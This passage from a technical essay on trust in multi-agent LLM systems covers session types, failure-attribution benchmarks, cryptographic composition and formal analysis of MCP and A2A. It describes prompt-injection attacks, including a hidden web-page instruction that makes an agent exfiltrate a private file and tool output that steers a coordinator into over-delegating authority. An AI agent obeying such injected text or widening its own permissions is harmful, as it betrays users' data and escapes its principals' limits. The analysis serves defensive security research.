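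The second limit brings back trust per counterparty, and with it the problem that one partner can use many names. With 20 names, B can take 100 euros under each and reach 2,000 again. A joint limit of, say, 500 euros for all suppliers that have never completed an order would cap this loss, but false names could use up that limit, as they could use up the keys in SAGA.

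## Finding and containing a failure

Suppose A receives a false invoice carrying B's stolen token. A cap on what B can claim would limit the loss even if nobody learns who sent the invoice. A signed record might identify the sender, but only after A has paid. Containment and attribution therefore need separate treatment. Attribution is easiest when the protocol specifies in advance who should send what, and when.

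### Giving every deviation a place

Multiparty session types describe a conversation among several parties. The designer writes a *global type*, which lists every message with its sender, its receiver and the kind of content it carries. Suppose A orders flour from B, and X, a haulier's agent, delivers it:

1. A → B: order
2. B → X: booking
3. X → B: date
4. B → A: date

A procedure called *projection* extracts each party's part of the conversation, its *local type*. X's local type is to receive a booking from B and then send B a date. It doesn't include A. A type checker compares each party's program with its local type before the program runs. If all the programs match, no party will receive a kind of message it can't handle, and the parties won't end up waiting for one another forever.

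If X's program sends a price instead of a date, the global type shows that the error is at step 3, in X's program. Without the global type, B's program might fail at step 4 when it tries to pass on the date, and B would look like the cause.

### Roles that may crash

Classic session types assume that no role fails. *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Scalas and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption optional. The designer lists the roles that are assumed never to crash during the session. Any other role may stop permanently at any moment. Messages to a crashed role disappear, and a role waiting for a message from it detects the crash and follows a separate branch of the protocol.

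Barwell, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types*, add such branches to global types. Their example has a client, an interface and a logger, and the flour order works in the same way. If A, B and X are all on the reliable list, the four steps above are the whole protocol. If the designer takes X off the list, the protocol splits at step 3:

- X → B: date, then B → A: date
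- X crashes, then B → A: no delivery

Only step 3 needs a crash branch, because it is the only step where anyone waits for X. B can send the booking at step 2 without one, because a sender doesn't wait. A doesn't need one either, since it waits only for B, which is still on the list. But A's local type must now accept "no delivery" as well as a date.

| Role taken off the list | Who waits for it | Steps that need a crash branch |
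|---|---|---|
| A | B, for the order | 1 |
| B | X, for the booking; A, for the date | 2 and 4 |
| X | B, for the date | 3 |

The reliable list is a trust assumption about a single session. A designer could treat B as reliable for a two-second price check but not for a three-week delivery.

Dropping the assumption makes a protocol much harder to check. In an example from Barwell, Scalas and colleagues, a client asks a server for an internet address. The original system has 10 states and 15 transitions between them. When the server may crash and a backup can take over, there are 101 states and 427 transitions, though some of the increase comes from the extra server. A person could easily miss a case, so the researchers use a program that explores every state.

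The theory also assumes that parties detect crashes accurately. Over the internet, B can't tell whether X has crashed or is slow. If B guesses wrong, it may tell A that there will be no delivery, and X's date may arrive shortly afterwards. A crash is also a fairly mild failure, because a crashed agent stops sending messages, while a compromised one keeps sending them.

### Monitors and blame

A can't read B's program, so A can't type-check it. In *Monitors and Blame Assignment for Higher-Order Session Types* (2016), Jia, Gommerstadt and Pfenning instead use a monitor on the connection to compare each message with the session type. If a message doesn't fit, the monitor raises an alarm and names a set of suspects. Jia and her co-authors prove that monitors don't change how well-typed programs behave, and that every set of suspects includes at least one compromised party.

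Monitoring may not identify a single culprit. Parties in the system can hand connections to one another, so if B passes its connection with A to X and the next message is wrong, suspicion may fall on both B and X. The result also depends on the monitor, since a compromised one could accuse anyone.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies projection to LLM agents. Its system, ZipperGen, takes one workflow that covers all the agents and generates a separate program for each. It treats every call to a model, a tool or a person as a black box with inputs and outputs of fixed types. One agent owns each choice or loop and tells the other agents involved what it decided.

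In one ZipperGen workflow, a planner decides whether a person should review its plan. If so, the reviewer and the agent that carries out the plan work at the same time, and a coordinator needs an answer from both. A coordinator that took messages in order of arrival could receive the result before the review and get stuck. To prevent this, the planner first notifies the coordinator that a review is coming, so the coordinator reads the review first.

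Bollig and colleagues prove that a run can continue to completion from any point it reaches, and they checked the proof by computer. The proof assumes that every loop ends and every call returns. It doesn't cover whether a model's answers are right or whether the agents complete their task.

In a small experiment, six models each had ten runs to write a ZipperGen workflow for a calculation. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed the software's checks at the first attempt, but only six gave the right answer. The instructions required a division by zero to make the whole result 0. The faulty workflows replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10, even though their messages had the right types and arrived in the right order.

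### Why a false message passes

The type checker, the monitor and ZipperGen would all accept B's promise to deliver on Tuesday even if B has no lorry, because they compare a message with a pattern, and any date fits the pattern here. Concordat, which offers a model only the tools its current state permits, has the same limit.

Some session-type systems let a designer make the pattern stricter by setting conditions on values. The protocol could then require a date within 14 days and a price below £2,000. This would catch absurd promises and some typing errors. But A can't tell from the messages whether a lorry will arrive, which is what matters to it.

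A also needs evidence it can show to others. If B later denies having promised Tuesday, the monitor's record will convince only those who trust the monitor.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

*PeerReview*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), describes a way to produce such evidence in ordinary distributed systems. Each party keeps a log that it can't secretly rewrite:

1. Each party records every message it sends or receives as a numbered entry. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the new entry and the previous hash: hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, k, entry k). A change to an old entry would therefore change every later hash.
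2. The sender of a message signs the latest number and hash and includes them with the message. This commits it to everything in its log so far. The receiver returns a signed commitment of its own to show that it has logged the message.
3. Certain other parties act as the sender's witnesses. They collect its commitments, ask for its log and check that the two agree.
4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the sender's program and compare the results with the messages it actually sent.

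If the results differ, anyone with the signed log and the reference program can repeat the test, so nobody has to trust the witnesses. A party that hasn't handed over its log may just be slow, so it is only under suspicion until it does.

Suppose the agents' program must send everyone the same answer about order 17, but D tells A that the order is void and B that it stands. If D keeps two versions of its log to hide this, A and B will hold two signed commitments with the same entry number but different hashes, which together prove that D cheated. If D instead records both messages in one log, the witnesses will find that the reference program would never have sent both.

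Under PeerReview, nobody can produce valid evidence against an honest party. If a fault affects the messages that honest parties receive, the witnesses eventually expose the faulty party or keep it under suspicion, as long as at least one witness is honest. This condition is often easier to meet than the one for agreement, which requires more than two-thirds of the group to be honest. But PeerReview only detects misconduct afterwards, so D's false answer may already have cost A money.

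This scheme works poorly for LLM agents. The test in step 4 works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs. A program that uses random numbers can log them, but a model that runs on someone else's servers may not give the same answer twice, and its provider may have replaced it by the time the witnesses check. B may also refuse to show witnesses a log that contains its other customers' prices.

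One compromise would be to log the model's answers as if they were outside inputs and rerun only the conventional code around the model. Witnesses could then prove that B's software exceeded a spending limit or skipped an approval, but not that the model made a bad decision, since the decision would count as an input. They might also miss an input that B had invented. If B made up X's delivery date and logged it as a phone call, the rerun would reproduce the false promise. Requiring X to sign its dates would prevent this, because B couldn't produce X's signature.

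### Tracing failures in teams of LLM agents

Most teams of LLM agents have neither a strict protocol nor a deterministic program, so when they fail, someone has to read the log and judge what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model can do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams trying to answer real-world questions.

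The task is to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction, followed by correct later steps, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent just over 84 hours labelling the runs, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o, which read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, with 14.2%. Random guesses would have scored about 21% and 12%, so the model often identified the right agent but found the exact step only slightly more often than chance.

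Two methods do much better by following information through the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier steps, marks the suspicious ones and traces their effects. In one run, a web agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer and gives the model full details only of the steps that appear to have contributed to it.

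| Benchmark | Method and model | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best original method for each column, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA (longer runs) | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

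The scores for DeFA and CoLFA come from different models, so they don't show which method is better. But the method does matter, since the best of the three original methods, using the same model as DeFA, found the exact step in only 31.5% of the Who&When runs.

Errors are still hard to locate in long logs. The 1,140 runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and the step CoLFA picked was within five steps of the error in only 36.2% of them. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to the Who&When questions but not to the LongRCA tasks, which may explain part of the gap. An investigator often won't have the correct answer either.

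The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark's creators made its 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful ones, so the cause of each failure is known, but the insertion can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one of the agent systems, the log almost always stopped recording the agent's reasoning after the inserted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning as the error was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the error labels also scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error.

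Models without that training lost at most nine points, and DeFA uses general models, so this trace probably doesn't explain its score. Even so, DeFA's 52.7% on the natural failures in Who&When is a better guide to its performance in real investigations than its 80.3% on inserted failures.

An investigator may also see less than these benchmarks provide. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete records, including what each agent received and how the system was set up. Its main method found the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the inputs and set-up details, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. When A deals with B over A2A, it similarly sees B's messages but not the instructions, tools or memory behind them. Rerunning the system from suspicious points raised step accuracy to 33%, but A can't rerun B's agent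 without B's help.

Investigators must also agree on what counts as responsibility. Suppose B quotes a false price and A's checking agent misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is B's quote, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Since the two benchmarks could assign responsibility differently for the same log, a contract between A and B would have to specify which rule applies.

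A similar question arises when an agent repeats someone else's mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) treats each handoff between steps as an implicit contract that requires the receiver to preserve the meaning of what it gets, avoid presenting a guess as a fact, and follow the task's requirements. The system judges whether the receiver introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one run, a program correctly named two towns, Braintree and Honolulu, and the next agent misread them as Honolulu and Quincy. The second agent was at fault, although the error first became visible in the final answer. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of these judgements on four sets of runs, and adding them raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

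Researchers have mostly tested these methods on unintentional mistakes or on errors they inserted themselves. A hostile agent could write its messages to make another agent look responsible for a failure, which would probably make the methods less accurate.

### Containing a failure without finding its cause

The Inter-Blockchain Communication protocol (IBC) moves tokens between blockchains, which are ledgers maintained by different groups of computers. Its token-transfer standard, ICS-20, limits the damage from a faulty blockchain without identifying who caused the fault.

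Suppose blockchain P has issued 1,000 coins, and users send 100 to blockchain Q and 50 to blockchain R. The coins stay on P, which locks 100 in an account reserved for its channel with Q and 50 in another for its channel with R. Q and R then issue vouchers for the same amounts. When a user sends a voucher back from Q, Q destroys it and P unlocks a coin from the account for that channel.

Suppose attackers gain control of Q's ledger and falsely report that it has destroyed 5,000 vouchers. P can pay out at most the 100 coins in Q's account. Honest people who hold Q's vouchers may lose everything, but the 50 coins locked for R are safe, and there are still only 1,000 coins on P. This limit holds even if P doesn't detect that Q has failed.

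The drawback appears when vouchers are passed on again. Suppose a user sends 20 of Q's vouchers to R, so R has 50 vouchers that came directly from P and 20 that came through Q. If R treated all 70 as the same token, only 50 would be backed by coins if Q failed. Holders would rush to redeem their vouchers for the remaining coins, and people who had never dealt with Q could be left with worthless ones.

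IBC avoids this by including the route in each voucher's name. The two kinds of voucher are different tokens and may trade at different prices, even though both represent the same coin on P. To convert one kind into the other, a user has to send the voucher back to P along its original route, then send the coin out again along the other route. This is inconvenient, but the vouchers carry different risks, because the indirect ones also depend on Q.

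The limit applies to each counterparty separately and equals the amount that users have sent there. If they had sent 900 coins to Q, the attackers could take 900. A could do the same by giving each supplier a prepaid balance of £2,000. A thief with B's token could then take at most £2,000 and couldn't touch the money for C or D, but A would have to move money out of B's balance before using it to pay C.

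### What an investigator learns from each scope

In the six-session example, A has two sessions each with B, C and D, and the thief has the token from B's second session. When the false invoice arrives, the token it carries tells the investigator more or less depending on its scope:

| Scope of the token | Sessions to examine | Suppliers that hold it | What the token leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
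| One session | 1 | B | Whether B or a thief sent the invoice |
| One counterparty | 2 | B | The same, and which of B's sessions leaked the token |
| The whole protocol | 6 | B, C and D | The same, and which supplier's copy leaked |

A token for each session narrows the search most, but the investigator also needs records from other sessions. One disputed invoice from B could be an accident, but four in a year suggest a pattern. Such patterns may be easier to find than the cause of a single failure. In a set of Who&When runs from one agent team, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible, even though they gave many wrong answers about individual runs. A can get both benefits by issuing a token for each session and filing the records under the supplier's lasting name.

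A marketplace-wide record can reveal more. If B sends the same false invoice to 30 buyers, each may see only a small billing error, while an investigator with all 30 records would see fraud. The marketplace would need a rule requiring members to share those records, and the investigator would learn a lot about honest members' business.

None of the three tokens shows whether B or the thief sent the invoice. Signed logs would help if the thief had only the token, because A would reject an invoice without B's signed commitment. If the thief also had B's signing key, the invoice would carry a valid commitment that conflicts with B's own log. Witnesses would have proof that B's key signed two different histories, and PeerReview would expose B as faulty. But B's owner may be the victim of the theft, so the investigator would still have to find out who was using the key.

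## What remains guaranteed when interactions are combined

A system can fail even when every part of it works. Suppose A and B share a secret key, and each checks the other's identity by sending a random number and expecting it back encrypted under that key. An attacker without the key opens a session with A and claims to be B, and A sends it the number N. The attacker then opens a second session with A, again as B, and sends N as its own challenge. A encrypts N and returns it. The attacker sends the result to A in the first session, and A accepts the attacker as B.

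The trick works only because the two sessions overlap. If A finished each session before starting the next, the attacker would get the answer too late. *On the Security of Password-Authenticated Quantum Key Exchange* (2019) distinguishes *sequential* composition, in which each run ends before the next begins, from *concurrent* composition, in which runs can overlap, and notes that a common style of security proof covers only sequential composition. An agent that negotiates with 50 suppliers at once needs a proof that covers concurrent composition.

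### Comparing a protocol with a perfect one

Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) sets out a kind of proof that still holds when other protocols run at the same time. It starts with an *ideal functionality*, an imaginary party that everyone trusts to do the task perfectly. To send a private order, A hands it to the ideal functionality, which hands it to B. An attacker may learn the order's length and delay its delivery, but can't read or change the order.

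The real protocol has only messages on a network, so the proof must show that an attacker gains nothing from the difference between it and the ideal functionality. The proof uses a *simulator*, a program that interacts with the ideal functionality and imitates what the attacker would have seen in the real protocol. For an encrypted order, the simulator receives only the order's length, so it might encrypt a string of zeros of that length.

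An *environment* then tries to tell the two cases apart. It stands for everything outside the protocol. It chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs, communicates with the attacker throughout the run and finally outputs 0 or 1. As *PRETTINESS* (2026) states the definition, a protocol π securely realises an ideal functionality F if

for every attacker there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish π with the attacker from F with the simulator.

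Any harm an attacker can do to the real protocol is therefore also possible against the ideal one, where the designer has already decided what an attacker may do.

### Replacing the ideal parts with real ones

Suppose a payment system uses the ideal private channel. Canetti's composition theorem states that if π realises the channel, the designer can replace the channel with π and the payment system stays as secure. *Universal Composability is Robust Compilation* (2019) explains that this lets the designer analyse the larger protocol with the ideal part, without analysing the encryption again.

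The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an environment could tell the payment system with π from the payment system with F. That environment and the rest of the payment system would form a larger environment that could tell π from F. But the proof for π already shows that no environment can do this.

If there are many copies of π, the argument replaces them one at a time. Let ε be the most by which any environment's chance of outputting 1 can differ between one real copy and one ideal copy. For n copies, the difference is at most

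n × ε.

With 500 open orders and ε = 10⁻¹², it is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The basic theorem has two conditions that matter for agents. First, each run needs a unique session identifier to distinguish it from other runs of the same protocol, as *Smart contracts meet quantum cryptography* (2019) explains. In the opening example, if A had encrypted the session's identifier along with N, its answer in the second session would have been useless in the first. MCP's current version has no session identifier, so a developer who wants this guarantee has to add one.

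The other condition is that the copies share no secrets or random choices. The proof treats all the other sessions as part of the environment, which doesn't have the keys inside π. If those sessions use the same keys, the environment can't run them and the proof fails.

The theorem preserves only what the ideal functionality guarantees. A's six capped sessions can still together exceed its £10,000 budget, because the ideal versions would allow that too. To limit the total, the designer must specify an ideal functionality that covers all six sessions. The ideal private channel also does not filter messages by content, so it would deliver a hostile instruction to B's model just as it would deliver an order for flour.

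### When sessions share a key

Real agents seldom have a new key for every session. If A signs all its orders with one long-term key, its sessions share a secret and the basic composition theorem doesn't apply. Canetti and Rabin address this case in *Universal Composition with Joint State* (2003) by treating the shared part as a single module that serves many sessions and requiring a proof that it behaves like a separate ideal functionality for each one. The designer can then analyse each session as if it had its own key.

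For signatures, one change is enough. A signs the session's identifier together with each message:

sig_A(session 17, "pay 100 euros").

If someone presents this signature in session 18, B rejects it because the identifier is wrong. Without the identifier, a payment that A approved in one session would also look approved in another.

The identifier doesn't help against a thief who has A's key. Joint state lets B reason about A's sessions separately, but B's assumption about the key still covers all its dealings with A.

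### When everyone shares the setup

Some protocols also need information that all participants use, such as a published random string. Suppose A wants to prove to B, without revealing its balance, that it can afford an order. A can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows B only that the statement is true. In the ideal version, a trusted party tells B "yes", and B has nothing it could use to convince C.

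In the usual security argument, the simulator creates the random string itself, along with a secret that lets it fake proofs. This is reasonable if the string belongs to one session. But if the string is public, C can also use it to check A's proof, so B can forward the proof and convince C that A has the money. The ideal version rules this out.

Canetti, Dodis, Pass and Walfish showed in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (2007) that a protocol can satisfy the earlier definition and still fail in this way. Their stricter definition gives the environment direct access to the shared setup, so the simulator must use the same string as everyone else. They proved that some basic tasks, including zero-knowledge proofs, can't meet this definition with a published random string alone, but that almost any task can with other kinds of setup.

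These three papers don't sort their results by scope of trust, but each corresponds fairly closely to one:

| What the sessions share | Nearest scope | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One session | A unique identifier for each session |
| A party's long-term key | One counterparty | That identifier in everything the key signs |
| Public setup | The whole protocol | A simulator that uses the same setup as everyone else |

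### Adding up what two protocols trust

Designers can use universal composability to check whether a guarantee still holds when protocols are combined. Mittal and Thakkar ask how much more trust a combination requires than its parts. In the simplest case, one protocol with two goals, the designer merges each weakest set of trust assumptions for the first goal with each weakest set for the second, then discards any merged set that contains another.

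Suppose the first goal needs A's key to be safe and N to be fresh, while the second needs either A's key or B's key to be safe. Merging these requirements gives {A's key, N} and {A's key, B's key, N}. The larger set contains the smaller one, so {A's key, N} is enough for both goals, and the second goal adds no new trust assumptions.

Two protocols that run side by side can also interfere with each other. Mittal and Thakkar prove that the combination needs at least the merged trust, provided that every attack on one protocol still works when both are running. It needs exactly the merged trust if and only if

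every minimal attack on the combination has a stopping set that contains the stopping set of a minimal attack on one of the parts.

Here, an attack's stopping set is the list of assumptions that would each rule it out. If the condition holds, any trust assumptions that rule out the attacks on the separate protocols also rule out the attacks on the combination.

A signed challenge and an attestation service have been used to test which guarantees remain when interactions are combined. In the challenge, A signs B's number N and both names. In the attestation service, C sends A a signed request, and A signs a value M with the names A and B to vouch for M to B. When each is used on its own, the challenge needs A's key to be safe and N to be fresh, while the attestation needs only A's key to be safe.

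| How A signs in the two protocols | Merged trust | Trust the combination needs |
|---|---|---|
| One key, with a label in each message to show its protocol | A's key, N | The same |
| A separate key for each protocol | Both of A's keys, N | The same |
| One key, no labels | A's key, N | No set of the candidates is enough |

Without labels, A signs messages of the same form in both protocols, which allows two new attacks. In the first, B sends the challenge N, and an attacker with C's stolen key asks A to vouch for N. A signs N with both names, and the attacker gives B the signed message as A's answer to the challenge. Ruling out this attack requires assuming that C's key is safe, which neither protocol required before.

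The second attack doesn't need a stolen key. The attacker sends A a value of its choice, disguised as a challenge from B. A signs it, and the attacker presents the signature to B as an attestation that A never gave. None of the candidate assumptions would stop this, so the designer has to change the messages. A label can tie each message to its protocol, as a session identifier ties it to its session, and adds only a few bytes.

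The theorem is proved, but the three results come from an analyser that searches a limited number of sessions. Mittal and Thakkar confirmed each result by trying every possible trust with the same analyser. They conjecture that the merged trust is always enough under *disjoint encryption*, which means neither protocol creates or opens the other's encrypted messages. An earlier theorem shows that such protocols don't interfere, but nobody has yet shown that its proof preserves the stopping sets. Until someone does, a designer who wants to know the exact trust should analyse the two protocols together.

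### Agents that connect several protocols

An LLM agent often carries text from one protocol to another, and no cryptographic label separates the text it reads from the actions it takes. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an attack reported by the security company Snyk. In that attack, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files. A hidden instruction in a web page makes the agent read a private file through the second server and send its contents out through the first.

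Both servers worked as designed, but the system lacked a rule that text from the web must not authorise the agent to read a local file and send it out. The first server controls web access, the second controls file conversion, and the agent's software chooses the tools, but none of them is designed to enforce such a rule.

Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread to search for such failures. People collect a protocol's specification and related documents, and AgentThread helps them turn each relevant rule into a record linked to its source. It then compiles the records into a model in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. The program TLC tries the possible sequences of up to 12 operations and returns the shortest one that breaks a given property. Where possible, AgentThread replays that sequence on real software.

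They applied it to MCP, A2A and three other protocols: the Agent Network Protocol, which focuses on identity; the Agent Communication Protocol, which focuses on communication between agents; and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. They checked each protocol against up to 11 properties. Of the 55 protocol-property pairs, 35 had a gap, 10 passed, and 10 were not applicable or not checked.

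The paper's main table lists 12 of the 35 gaps as confirmed on real software. But its summary of the tests includes confirmed failures for the Agent Client Protocol, where the main table shows none. The count of 12 is therefore uncertain, although the results for MCP and A2A are the same in both places.

### Thirty failures in eight combinations

Zheng and colleagues then joined the models in pairs, with a bridge, such as a coordinating agent, carrying information from one protocol to the other. They wrote 43 security obligations for the eight combinations, and TLC found sequences that violated 30 of them.

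| Combination | Obligations | Broken | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge expands an agent's authority |
| Two chained MCP servers | 7 | 5 | Hostile text passes along the chain |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Hostile text leads to actions on the user's computer |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two protocols define authority differently |
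| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | An action avoids a request for consent |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender delivers unsafe content |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much |
| A2A across federated systems | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as it crosses between systems |

The Agent Network Protocol has the strongest built-in identity checks of the five protocols, but its combinations did no better than most. Identity checks verify who sent a message, but they don't limit what its content can lead a model to do.

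The researchers chose the 43 obligations, so 30 out of 43 doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. Of these obligations, 31 check whether the combination opens a path for an attack, and the other 12 check whether the bridge itself behaves properly, for example by not inventing a login. A short sequence is enough to show that a model can fail, but an obligation that passes within the 12-operation limit might still fail in a longer run or with more agents.

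There is also less evidence from running software for combinations. Only nine of the 80 software tests covered them, and these involved either two MCP servers or MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. Four of the nine inspected code without running it. The results for the other six combinations, including MCP with A2A, come only from models.

### How authority escapes its limits

In three of AgentThread's counterexamples, authority extends beyond the scope its owner intended. The first two occur within a single protocol, so they aren't among the 30, but a bridge could carry their effects into other protocols.

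In the MCP model, nothing revokes the credential when a client closes its session, so the credential outlives the session even without an attacker. The specification recommended limiting a token's lifetime but didn't require revoking it when the session ended. Authority that A meant to grant for one session therefore lasts until the token expires, and anyone who steals the token before then can use it.

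**An agent can pass on more permission than it received.** Suppose A lets B read order 17, and B then gives X permission to read and change it. A2A's specification had no rule against this, so Zheng and colleagues class it as a design gap rather than a violation. The result shows that A2A itself doesn't prevent the problem, but a server still could by checking X's request against its own records and refusing the change.

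**Tool output becomes authority.** This one is from the model that combines MCP and A2A:

1. An MCP tool returns hostile text to a coordinating agent, which acts as the bridge.
2. The text influences the coordinator's next decision.
3. The coordinator delegates a task over A2A and gives the recipient more authority than its original grant.
4. Neither protocol has a complete record of what happened, because the bridge lies outside both.

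For example, a supplier's web page could state that X needs permission to change payment details, and the coordinator could grant it. MCP alone has no delegation and A2A alone has no tool output, so analyzing either one separately would miss the full attack. The model has no language model in it and just allows the text to steer the coordinator. It therefore shows that the attack is possible under the rules, but not how often a real language model would comply.

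One part of this chain has direct evidence. MCP's specification required servers to sanitise tool output, but five hostile texts passed through the software kit unchanged. Official example servers for web pages, databases and code repositories also passed on all 11 hostile inputs they received. This clearly breaches the requirement, though it is hard to see how a server could fully meet it, since a tool that fetches web pages has to return their text.

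### What has changed since the tests

Zheng and colleagues used the November 2025 version of the MCP specification and version 1.26.0 of its software kit. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol sessions, so the first counterexample can't occur in its original form. The underlying problem may well remain, because a token can still be valid after the work it was meant for has ended. If anything, the end of that work is now harder to identify, since the protocol no longer marks it.

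The A2A test used version 0.3.25 of the software kit, and A2A is now at version 1.0. The current specification still leaves each agent to set its own limits on authority, so the second counterexample probably still applies, but confirming this would require rerunning the test. The third counterexample depends on both protocols and on the bridge, which neither revision controls.

New versions may not solve the problem of responsibility either. Zheng and colleagues examined who was supposed to enforce each control in four of the protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification named a responsible party but the software kit gave that party no way to enforce the control. None of the protocols assigned responsibility for the bridge.

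### Rules to test against

In an earlier paper, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, proposed 11 principles for agent protocols, written precisely enough for a program to check. One requires that when a session closes, its credentials are revoked. Another requires that whatever A delegates to B is a subset of what A originally held:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original capabilities[A].

*Composition safety* requires each protocol to keep its security properties when a bridge connects it to another. For instance, a fault in one protocol must not give any agent in the other more authority than that agent was originally granted. At least one of the protocols must also record the bridge's actions.

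Zheng and Zhang checked 21 such properties in five combinations, and 20 (95%) failed. The failure rate in AgentThread's larger set was 70%. The two papers cover different combinations and obligations, so the lower rate may not mean that the protocols have become safer. Zheng and Zhang call the earlier results preliminary and are withholding the full attack sequences until the affected developers have had time to respond.

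AgentRFC lets developers find violations before release, but they still have to design the repairs. AgentRFC's models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities, so passing its tests does not prove that a protocol is free of violations in general.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose to build the limits into agents' credentials. A central registry signs an identity card for each agent, which includes the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. When A contacts B, the session's permissions are

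S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B,

where S_A and S_B are the limits on the two cards and S_policy is what B chooses to allow A. Suppose A may read orders, place orders and pay, while B may read orders, place orders and send invoices. They have the first two permissions in common. If B's policy allows A only to read orders, then that is all the session permits.

An agent can create a card for a helper only if the helper's permissions are a subset of its own. The helper's card can't outlast the agent's, and revoking the agent's card also revokes the helper's.

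| Failure | What AgentRFC would test | What InterSAGE would do |
|---|---|---|
| A credential outlives its session | Whether closing the session revokes it | Give session tokens a limited life |
| An agent passes on too much | Whether the delegated permissions are a subset | Refuse to sign a card with extra permissions |
| Tool output becomes authority | Whether a fault in one protocol adds authority in the other | Block new permissions, but not misuse of existing ones |

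InterSAGE's subset rule is a convincing answer to excessive delegation, as long as every service checks the cards. But intersecting the two agents' permissions may be too strict for ordinary trade. A might hire B to send invoices because A can't send them itself. Under a literal reading of the formula, their session loses that permission.

Most of InterSAGE's other guarantees are assertions so far. Zou and colleagues write that they "prove" the main security properties, but they give informal arguments and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later work. They also argue that the design is safe under composition because each of its four layers relies only on the layers below. That argument concerns InterSAGE's own layers, whereas AgentThread found its failures at the bridges between separate protocols.

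The exchange that opens a session shows why a detailed proof matters. A's software signs a random number and sends it with the signature to B's software, which replies with its own signed number. Both sides compute a "shared secret" by hashing the two numbers and the two signatures. But all four values have crossed the network, so an eavesdropper could compute the secret too, unless another layer such as HTTPS encrypts the connection.

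Each side also signs its own number rather than the other's. An attacker who recorded B's number and signature could therefore send them to A in a later session and pose as B. Zou and colleagues say that each number expires and works only once, but the signature covers neither the time nor the intended recipient. The signed challenge that Mittal and Thakkar analyse avoids this problem because A signs B's number together with both names.

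The design also concentrates trust in the registry. Zou and colleagues assume that the registry's signing key is safe and treat its theft as outside the protocol's scope. Anyone who stole the key could issue cards with any permissions.

InterSAGE also doesn't cover hostile text that makes an agent misuse the authority it already has. If text on a web page leads A to order 500 kilos of flour it doesn't need, A still has permission to place the order, the session still allows it and the signed record is still accurate. One way to narrow this gap, suggested by AgentThread's models, is to give each bridge an explicit list of rights. A bridge that could read files or use the network, but not both, couldn't have carried out Snyk's attack. Like APC's prohibited pairs, though, this restriction would also block some legitimate tasks.

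## Recovering after a compromised interaction

Suppose A discovers on Monday that a thief has been using B's token since Friday. A has to end the thief's access, make its communication with B safe again, undo what the thief did, and decide whether to keep dealing with B. The scope of trust that makes one of these tasks easy can make another harder.

### How long a cancelled token keeps working

A can revoke a token, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Notice of the revocation takes time to reach everyone who relies on the token, and the thief can keep using it in the meantime. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a problem in computer processors. Each core keeps its own copy of data from main memory, so when one core changes the data, the others may keep reading an old copy. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that may have changed since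 A issued the token.

Parakhin adapts four methods that chip designers use for old copies. If an agent makes v requests per unit of time, each method limits the number of unauthorised requests after a revocation:

| Method | What ends the access | Most unauthorised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The issuer notifies every holder | v × network delay |
| Periodic check | The agent asks the issuer at fixed intervals | v × (network delay + interval) |
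| Expiry | The token reaches the end of its life | v × lifetime |
| Request limit | The token runs out after n requests | n |

Only the last limit is independent of the agent's speed. If the agent has made k requests since it last renewed the token, it can make n − k more before it has to go back to the issuer, which will refuse to renew it.

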